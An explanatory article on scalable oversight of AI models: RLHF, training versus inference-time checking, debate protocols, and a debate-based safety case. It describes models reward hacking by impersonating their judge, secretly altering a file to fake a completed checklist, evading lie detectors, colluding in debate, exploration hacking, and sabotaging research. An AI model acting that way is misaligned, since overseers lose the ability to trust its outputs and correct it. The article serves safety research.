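# Scalable oversight of superhuman AI: training models to be honest and catching false or harmful outputs

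## What scalable oversight is and why it gets harder

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the problem of keeping feedback or checks on an AI model's work reliable when the model is more capable than whoever judges it. The problem arises because developers train language models partly on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They often cannot when the answer is a long proof, a large body of code or a plan whose effects appear only years later, and a model trained on their judgements may learn to produce work that merely looks right to them.

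### How human feedback trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The learned behaviour is called the system's policy. For many tasks nobody can write a rule that computes the right reward, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's judgements. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari video games, a person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The policy was trained with those predictions as its reward, and the person compared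 new clips of its latest behaviour as training continued.

For a language model, the two clips become two answers to the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the answers, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores, gives the probability that the human prefers $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

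The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, much as in chess Elo ratings. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the comparisons. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers with high scores. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves far from the model they started with.

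Christiano and colleagues' method saved human time because it needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

But information about quality enters this chain only through the human choices. Suppose that judges who see a fluent wrong answer beside a clumsy right one pick the wrong one 70% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 points, and the policy learns to give fluent wrong answers. A million more comparisons from the same judges would only make the estimate of that 0.85 more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random. But random errors favour neither answer, so they average out over many comparisons, while a bias that the judges share does not. *Open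 Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that annotators' mistakes can correlate and that feedback on advanced systems will typically carry biases that nobody has identified.

RLHF was meant for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't demonstrate it. For example, most people can't do a backflip but can tell whether a robot has done one. RLHF therefore still relies on people being able to recognise the behaviour they want.

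### From cost to competence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "scalable oversight" among five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. The difficulty described in the paper was the amount of human time that oversight takes, whereas the term now mostly refers to overseeing superhuman models. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want roughly what would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. They rely instead on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that signal may learn to cover up the mess. The robot should also throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. People in the office could settle any doubtful case, but the robot cannot keep asking them.

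In each of these cases the human knows the answer, or could find it by checking carefully. The remedies in the 2016 paper therefore aim to reduce the amount of human evaluation needed. The main one is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the system receives its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and has to learn which more easily obtained signals predict it. The simplest experiment the paper suggests is to reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts and test whether the system learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every attempt. RLHF, which came a year later, also addresses this version of the problem, because the reward model scores outputs that people don't have time to score themselves.

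The meaning of scalable oversight later changed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that once AI reaches general intelligence, oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because people will at some point be unable to tell whether the system is serving or deceiving them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as providing reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. This includes cases where a model knows things its supervisors do not or misleads them on purpose. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) define it as "effectively supplying human feedback to potentially superhuman AI models",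 with no mention of data efficiency or human effort.

The 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations still defines scalable oversight by limited resources and bandwidth. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broader survey, attributes the difficulty both to the expense of frequent evaluation and to complex behaviour that is hard to evaluate on any budget.

### Why the problem grows with capability

The most obvious reason oversight gets harder is that models produce text far faster than people read it, as software teams that review AI-written code already find. Reviewers under this load become slower and less accurate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* lists flagging attention, time pressure and lack of interest in the task among the causes of simple mistakes, and notes that people whose job is to supply human judgement increasingly use chatbots to do the work. More staff and better working conditions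 would help with all of these problems.

Oversight is harder when nobody on the staff has the knowledge to judge a model's output. An evaluator may be able to read every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. More time helps somewhat, since evaluators can study or consult someone who knows the field. But as models take on work at the edge of human knowledge, fewer people will know enough to help, and eventually there may be none.

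Optimisation against the judge adds a different difficulty, because it changes which mistakes the judge makes. A judge might wrongly approve one in a hundred answers from an untrained model. Training makes approved answers more likely, including the wrongly approved ones. If these are easier to produce than good answers, they will make up far more than one in a hundred of the trained model's answers. The judge's accuracy before training therefore gives little assurance about its accuracy afterwards. Stronger models explore a wider range of outputs, so training has more chances to find the judge's rare errors.

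*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had closed around the ball and gave positive feedback. Such errors can occur without any intention to deceive. The paper also cites a later case in which a language model altered a file, unseen by a simulated evaluator, which made it appear that the model had completed a checklist.

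Their paper gives this failure a mathematical form. Let $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) stand for everything the AI did in one attempt. The human cares about certain features of it, such as "the ball is in the hand". Write $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ for the degree to which feature $\omega$ is really present, and $R_\omega$ for how much the human values that feature. The true value of the attempt is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega$$

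The human, however, does not judge $\xi$ directly. The human receives an observation $o$, here the video, and forms a belief $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ about how far each feature is present. The feedback then follows

$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

The values $R_\omega$ are the same in both lines, so the human wants the right things and is mistaken only about what happened. Subtracting the true value from the feedback leaves

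$$G_O(o) - G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \bigl(\varepsilon_\omega(o) - \lambda_\omega(\xi)\bigr) R_\omega$$

Training on this feedback rewards a policy as much for widening this gap as for doing better work. In the robot hand example, suppose the only feature is a grasped ball, with value 1. A real grasp has $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. A hand that hovers in front of the ball has $\lambda = 0$, but from the camera's angle $\varepsilon$ is still 1. Both earn the maximum score, so if hovering is easier, training will tend to settle on it. The same equations cover lack of expertise. An evaluator who sees the whole attempt, so that $o = \xi$, can still have false beliefs about it, as the reader of the difficult proof does.

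Lang and Forré propose modeling the evaluator's beliefs. If designers knew that the evaluator believed the ball was in the hand, they could attribute the positive feedback to grasping instead of hovering. This can still leave the evaluator's true values ambiguous. If no observation ever leads the evaluator to believe that a feature is present, the feedback carries no information about that feature's value. The ambiguity vanishes when the evaluator's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can actually occur. Lang and others (2024) had treated a belief as a probability distribution over whole sequences of states, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic for humans.

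Correcting for an evaluator's false beliefs requires knowing what they are. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features a person has in mind. They show that, under certain conditions, a looser model is enough if it can represent everything the exact model could. They suggest building this model from large pretrained AI models, but the suggestion is preliminary and the paper is entirely theoretical. The equations are already useful for diagnosing the problem, but experiments are still needed to show whether they can help fix it.

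### A difference of degree

Oversight can fail even before models pass human level, because reviewers have limited time for each item. People could judge most of what an AI model does if they spent enough time on it. Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a company's software, and a reviewer can read the new code, the tests, and the full record of what the agent did. A good reviewer would probably find a planted security hole given a week, but would probably miss it given ten minutes. A team with 1,000 hours of reviewing time can produce 60,000 one-minute verdicts or 100 ten-hour ones. On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better verdicts out of each hour.

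This is in effect the 2016 meaning applied to much stronger models. The first models that could do serious damage may be only somewhat more capable than people. An entire company scrutinizing a harmful action by such a model would probably catch it, but one reviewer with ten minutes could easily miss it. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, in which case developers would do better to buy a few very careful labels than the many quick ones they buy now. Review also slows down an agent that must wait for a verdict before each risky step.

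The quantitative view has limits. Some actions may be so subtle that a proper review would cost more than the whole project, which makes reviewing them impossible in practice. A larger budget also doesn't remove the pressure of optimisation. If reviewers spend ten hours on every verdict, training still favours errors that take eleven hours to find. The quantitative view is therefore most convincing about volume, fairly convincing about expertise, and least convincing about optimisation.

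### Tasks with and without an answer key

How much scalable oversight matters depends on the task. Some tasks have automatic ground truth, meaning a machine can check whether the answer is correct. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a game has a score. Other tasks, which researchers often call fuzzy, have no such check. These include giving legal advice, writing a research plan, and judging whether code will be easy to maintain. Developers can train models on checkable tasks with little human judgement, but on fuzzy tasks they have to rely on it, with or without help.

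Experimenters need correct answers to find out whether an oversight method works, so they test it on tasks that have them, even though the method is meant for tasks that don't. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that the methods that do well in their experiments may do so only where ground truth exists.

A recent episode suggests that even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, the checkable part of the work is smaller than it seems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came out of an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a certificate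 for each argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In the October release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean certificate, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November. People have to check the rest by reading the proofs.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on, and OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. A company representative said OpenAI had released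 about half the results without fully verifying them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to prove correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part that Lean has not checked.

Reading AI-written proofs is slow, and sometimes even experts cannot follow them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who learned that one of his favourite problems had been solved but could not understand the paper. The writer also asked ChatGPT about at least one of the prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. A reader who could not follow the proof had no quick way to tell whether the older model's verdict or the newer model's proof was right. In late November, the number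 theorist Dongryul Kim said that the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had made his own work easier, but that he still did not know whether anyone understood it. The proof had yet to pass review, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks from the Financial Times.

Even for the results it covers, Lean confirms only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one in the paper and, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, whether the result is new or important. In September, OpenAI published a separate proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University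 of Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Even so, Lean had not checked the written proof, so its certificate was not a reason to trust the paper.

The episode is good evidence that the volume of output and the expertise needed to check it make oversight harder, but not that optimisation does. A sign error is an ordinary mistake, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model had learned to write flawed proofs that reviewers would accept.

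### Proposed protocols

In most proposals for scalable oversight, AI models help the judge under a protocol, a fixed procedure that sets who says what and how the judge reaches a verdict. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the judge, and the hope is that debaters will not benefit from lying when an opponent can expose the lie. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which the experimenter may have assigned at random. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate. In critique, a model looks for faults in another model's output or in its own, so that the judge can examine a specific complaint instead of searching the whole output.

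In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and that model helps with still harder questions. Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to evaluation. People first use RLHF to train a model on a task they can judge, then use its help to judge a model's outputs on a harder task, and repeat this with increasingly hard tasks. Bowman and colleagues group both methods with self-critique, since in each case people supervise a model with the help of an assistant that they supervise in the same way.

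The online essay *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that this kind of argument proves one system safe by assuming that its assistant was safe, when nobody yet knows how to build the first safe assistant. It argues that developers should instead keep to tasks that people can competently judge for themselves. One reply in the comments is that companies will keep building more capable models anyway, and that models trained only on signals from the outside world would get steadily better at manipulating those signals. The objection is strongest when the first assistant already does work that people cannot check. If people can check all of that assistant's work, the chain has a starting point, and the open question is how much reliability each further step loses.

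Training-time oversight uses a scalable oversight protocol to supply the training signal, with the aim of making honesty the behaviour that earns the model the most reward. Inference-time oversight uses the protocol to check a finished model's outputs or actions and catch false or harmful ones before anyone relies on them.

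## Training a model to be honest versus catching it when it is not

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues separate training-time oversight from inference-time oversight. They describe the first as a search for something to extend or replace RLHF for superhuman models, and the second as designing rules that get AIs to be truthful or useful. Researchers propose the same protocols for both problems, especially debate, but evidence that a protocol works for one does not necessarily show that it works for the other, because a checker that is good at catching false outputs can still be a bad source of reward.

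### What counts as success

Training-time oversight succeeds if honesty earns more than every dishonest strategy the model can find. Let $R$ be the reward that the protocol gives, and $S$ the set of dishonest strategies that training can reach. The condition is

$$E[R \mid \text{honest}] > \max_{s \in S} E[R \mid s]$$

where $E$ is the average over the training questions. The maximum matters because reinforcement learning makes the best-paid behaviour more common. A single profitable kind of lie breaks the condition, however badly all other lies do. The set $S$ also grows as models become more capable and training runs become longer. The agent score difference, the metric that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose, measures the gap between arguing for the true answer and arguing for the false one, but only for the arguments that the tested model happens to produce.

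Even when the condition holds, training has to find the honest policy, and the model has to stay honest on questions unlike those it trained on.

Inference-time oversight needs a checker with two low error rates, the share of false outputs it passes and the share of true outputs it flags. A checker that flags everything misses no false outputs, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish them from true ones. How low the rates need to be depends on how often the model produces false outputs and how much harm one of them can do.

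### One checker in both roles

Suppose a checker passes 95% of true outputs and 10% of false ones. A developer runs it on 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are false.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| False outputs | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flags are right, because true outputs outnumber false ones 49 to 1 and even a small error rate on true outputs produces many false alarms. But only 0.2% of the outputs that pass are false, compared with 2% before the check. The checker is useful if someone has time to review 670 flags.

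Now suppose the developer uses the same checker as a reward, with 1 point for a pass and 0 for a flag. A model that knows the answers earns 0.95 on average by being honest, and the average lie earns 0.10. Honesty therefore earns far more than lying on average, but a rare kind of lie can earn more than honesty. Suppose one in a hundred of the untrained model's lies is of a kind that passes 99% of the time, perhaps because it cites a source that the checker cannot open. These lies earn 0.99 on average, but they make up only two of the 10,000 outputs, which is too few to show up in the 10% average.

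In a toy model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of every strategy by the reward it earns, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one. Ordinary lies shrink about tenfold per round relative to honest answers. After three rounds, only two or three outputs in 10,000 are false, so the model's measured accuracy is high, but more than nine in ten of those false outputs pass the checker. The special lie grows about 4% per round relative to honest answers, so its odds double every 17 rounds, and after about 206 rounds it is as common as honest answers. At that point, 51% of the outputs that pass the checker are false.

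The checker has not changed, but its 10% pass rate for false outputs applied to the lies of an untrained model, and the trained model tells different ones. The developer therefore can no longer rely on the checker at inference time either.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw something similar at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge, here a weaker model that stayed fixed, supplies the reward. When no opponent criticised its solutions, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% of the time by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to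 500.

Training a model with an imperfect lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a detector to recognise deception from a model's internal activations and used it to help label the training data. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. If the detector catches a fraction $d$ of lies, the average lie earns $2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$, which is less than a truthful answer earns when $d$ exceeds one third. Some of the models still learned to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of their answers. Their training method had them try out their own answers, so they could discover lies that the detector missed. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when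 a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. A better detector lowers the reward for lying, while the penalty and the fixed set of answers reduce the number of lies that the model can find.

Developers can also keep a checker out of training and use it only as a final test. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who discards every failure and tries another idea ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs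 only a slight change to pass, the chance of getting an aligned model probably stays at 10%.

The example favours testing. MacDermott acknowledges that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, the developer's chance rises to only 2%. One reader objected that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps little. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment, and argues that some belong in training while others are better held in reserve. That seems right, but a measure held in reserve only helps if it catches failures that the measure used as the reward misses.

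### Cost

Training-time oversight adds work during training but none afterwards. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate took more training steps to reach its best accuracy than a single model did. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and used only about half of each batch to train the model to solve problems and the other half to train it to criticise solutions. But the finished model answers on its own, so the amount of oversight doesn't grow with the number of queries.

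Inference-time oversight adds work to every query. If a person needs ten minutes to review a flag, the 670 flags in the example take 112 hours to review, including 82 hours on true outputs. Checking only a random sample takes less work and gives an estimate of how often the model is wrong, but it does not stop false outputs outside the sample. Checking every output makes the most sense when there are few queries and mistakes have serious consequences.

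### Rare errors

Training rewards average performance, so it puts little pressure on rare failures. If a model is honest in 9,999 answers out of 10,000 and tells an ordinary lie in the other, then with the checker above, that lie lowers its average reward by only 0.85/10,000, or 0.000085. This gives training almost no signal for removing the lie. Whether such rare lies are acceptable depends on how much damage one of them can do.

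Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) makes this dependence precise. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, $k$ the delay before retraining takes new decisions into account, and $T$ the number of decisions in all. The goal is for the total value to fall short of what an aligned model would achieve by at most

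$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

where the $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage a model can do before retraining corrects it. Because the bound grows with the square root of $T$, the loss per decision shrinks as $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, and after enough decisions it becomes negligible.

Christiano argues that ordinary training, continued during use, would be enough to reach this goal if developers had a perfect objective. The known proofs require a convex loss function (one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have, so he extends the result to them with a heuristic argument. A low-stakes setting also excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people, but serious harm is still possible because a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understood.

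In a high-stakes setting, a single action can do irreversible damage. Retraining the model afterwards is too late, so harmful actions have to be stopped beforehand. A checker that misses one false output in ten is not reliable enough for this, and the need for a checker doesn't mean that existing ones are good enough.

### Changes of task

After training, people will give the model tasks its developers did not anticipate. A model that learned to be honest about mathematics may not be honest about medicine, because many policies would have earned the same reward in training. An inference-time check at least examines the model's output on the new task, but the judge may be as unprepared for the task as the model is.

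In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman proposes training human judges extensively in fields where answers can be checked, then having them judge in harder and more alien ones. He calls it a big open question whether their skill will carry over. A change of task therefore threatens both kinds of oversight, because neither the model's honesty nor the judge's competence may carry over to the new task.

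Christiano's solution is to keep retraining the model on new tasks as they arrive. The model may behave badly for a while, but in a low-stakes setting this does little harm in total. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in an online essay on supervising models stronger than their supervisors, suggests narrowing the gap between the training tasks and the new ones. Developers could train on subjects that people can evaluate well and that are about as hard as the subject they care about. For example, they could use the design of secure cryptographic protocols as a stand-in for AI safety research, which may be no harder but has been studied for less time. He expects good behaviour to carry over more easily from one hard subject to another than from easy questions to hard ones. But a deceptive model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in the one developers can check.

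### Collusion between models

Debate gives the judge useful information only if both debaters try to win. If the debaters are copies of an already misaligned model, they may prefer to fool the judge together, with one lying and the other objecting only weakly.

Suppose the judge accepts a lie 90% of the time when the critic stays quiet about it and 10% of the time when the critic exposes it. The critic's reward is one minus the judge's acceptance rate, so it earns 0.1 by staying quiet and 0.9 by exposing the lie. During training, collusion is unstable because each time the critic exposes a lie, the high reward makes it more likely to do so again. Once training ends, the same scores have no effect because they no longer update the model. If both copies of the model are then disposed to let the lie pass, the critic has no incentive to expose it.

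In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are more optimistic about using debate to train models than to check a model that developers already suspect. In their view, training starts with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and then steadily rewards them for competing.

The argument depends on that benign start. Training can only reinforce behaviour the critic sometimes shows, so a misaligned critic could avoid ever exposing a lie in order to prevent training from rewarding it for doing so, which researchers call exploration hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested training on a solver prompted to give wrong answers and, in some runs, a critic prompted to mislead the judge. Training overrode the solver's instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual level. But the researchers call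 this a relatively mild test, since a model instructed to mislead may have no stake in doing so. They have not yet tested models that learned misaligned behaviour in earlier training.

A benign start also does not protect against mistakes that both debaters share. If neither notices a flaw in an argument, the judge hears no objection, just as if they had colluded.

Radhakrishnan recommends evaluating every oversight protocol under two assumptions. If the model is not scheming (deliberately undermining its overseers), experimenters can hold back the correct answers and measure how well the protocol does. If the model may be scheming, a red team should prepare copies that try to defeat the protocol, and the protocol's designers should have to show that it still works on those copies. He thinks the second test may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internals, because the red team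 could alter those internals in ways a real scheming model could not. The second test is more relevant for a debate used as a check, though, because the test's results do not depend on the debaters' goodwill.

### What researchers want from debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. A human would judge each debate, and training would reward the winner.

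Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate mainly for training. One model proposes a solution and a critic attacks it, but at deployment they keep only the first solution. The critic's job is to make the reward accurate. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues the case as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie, provided that the solver ends up giving correct and aligned answers. They mainly want to prevent the misalignment that can grow out of mistakes in supervision. For example, a coding agent that earns reward by altering its tests could learn the broader lesson that the ends justify the means. They also see a use for debate as a check, but only on models that have already been through debate training. Developers could then run the full debate on some outputs to look for bad behaviour.

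Bowman wants trustworthy answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. His debaters also learn by reinforcement learning from the judge's confidence, but the debate is part of the output, because the judge's reasons for accepting an answer make it trustworthy. The judge should accept an answer only after seeing fully satisfactory evidence for it. If one side argued much better but did not prove its case, the judge should still report 50-50. Bowman is content for many debates to end this way as long as the judge is right in those that reach a verdict.

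In the earlier example, he would gladly replace the original checker with one that passes only half of the true outputs and 1% of the false ones. It would reject 4,900 true outputs, but only two of the 4,902 it passed would be false, or 0.04% instead of 0.2%. This would be a bad trade for a chatbot that has to answer everyone, but a good one for a company deciding whether to believe a model's claim that a system is safe. Bowman has the second use in mind. He describes debate with a small group of highly trained judges as a last resort for verifying safety, or for testing whether cheaper methods of getting the truth work. He says a human judge would be the most reliable, while a simulated judge could serve for other questions. A successful case might often come close to a proof, which would make debates long and expensive.

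Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to do nearly all the judging in training. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too many for a person to evaluate quickly. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol.

A critic that bluffs is a bigger problem for Bowman than for the DeepMind team, since his judges have to rely on what they read. An audience member at his talk raised the game-theoretic worry that the best strategy for the debater with the false answer might be to hide its errors in the judge's blind spots. Bowman replied that careful judges would probably learn to recognise any fallacy pointed out to them often enough. He conceded that nobody should rely on the method if some flaws in human reasoning resist such training. The method also fails if the simplest argument for the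 right answer is too complex for any human judge to follow.

### A safety case that joins the two

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines debate training with checks during use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sketches how a developer might make such an argument in future, but much of the evidence the argument would need does not exist yet.

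In this setting, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. The main danger examined is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the model advises the developers and cannot run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks, and returns a document like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

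Developers first train the model through debate. During use, debates continue to evaluate every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. They also train a version of the model to check the finished paper by debate, and use the paper only if it passes in every one of $n$ debates. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could win more by changing its policy.
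2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate during use below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. A model with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the model as much as a lie.

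The first claim is most vulnerable to exploration hacking. Reward can stop rising because the debaters have found their best strategies, or because they are exploration hacking, which means they avoid trying better ones. The developer would need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to have a trusted model attempt each question many times and keep the best attempt, which sets a minimum for how much exploration should improve the results. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

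For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks a human judge about each. This would be impractical to run, so the developer would need a mathematical proof that debate reaches almost the same answers. Even then, the procedure could give wrong answers, because the judges might share biases or a debater might use a term in different senses in different branches of the argument, where no single judge would notice. The developer would also replace the human judge with a model that simulates one, and this model could misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. To make collusion unlikely, the judge model must therefore start out benign too.

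The third claim depends heavily on the second. Retraining corrects errors that the debates catch, and it cannot correct those that they miss. If some kind of false answer beats honesty in the debates, continued training will make it more common, as with the special lie in the worked example. Adding the remaining error rate to Christiano's bound gives

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T)$$

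The new term grows in proportion to $T$, so the loss per decision never falls below about $\rho\varepsilon'$, however long training continues. The argument works only if the error rate is very low or each error does little damage.

The fourth claim is meant to provide such a setting. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. Ten bad actions would be expected, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But a scheming model's errors need not be independent. It could average 1% over 100 such runs by making all 1,000 of its bad actions in a single run. Resetting the datacentre prevents one run from passing messages to the next, but the model could still use some feature of the question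 as a signal to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the model might coordinate across runs without any communication between them, because every run uses the same underlying model. The developer would therefore need to bound the errors in each run, which is much harder than bounding the average.

Repeating the final check has a similar weakness, because it does little to stop false papers that exploit a systematic flaw in the debate. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, only one in 1,000 passes all three. True papers that each have a 95% chance of passing a single debate pass all three 86% of the time. But a false paper that exploits a systematic flaw and passes each debate 99% of the time passes all three 97% of the time.

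*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of how alignment researchers use safety cases. It argues that engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have tended to present arguments after development to justify deployment. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, in which developers choose a restricted setting before training and continue to correct the model during use. But the sketch lists few hazards and examines only research sabotage in detail, leaving malicious code and the model's escape from the datacentre to similar arguments.

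Buhl and colleagues do not think a developer could make a strong case with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems could do useful alignment research under the paper's restrictions, and that parts of the method would extend to higher stakes. For example, the model could propose many actions, and debates could evaluate them before it carried any out. This would lower the error rate of the actions it takes, but a single bad action that passed the debates could still be catastrophic.

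## Proofs that honesty can be the winning strategy

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs a proof that debate rewards correct answers. Researchers have worked on such proofs since 2018. They describe a debate as a game with exact rules, then work out which strategy wins when both sides play as well as possible.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines a zero-sum game for two AI players and a human judge. Both players see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the debate and picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. After training, the model only has to state its answer.

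The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope that both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only its own.

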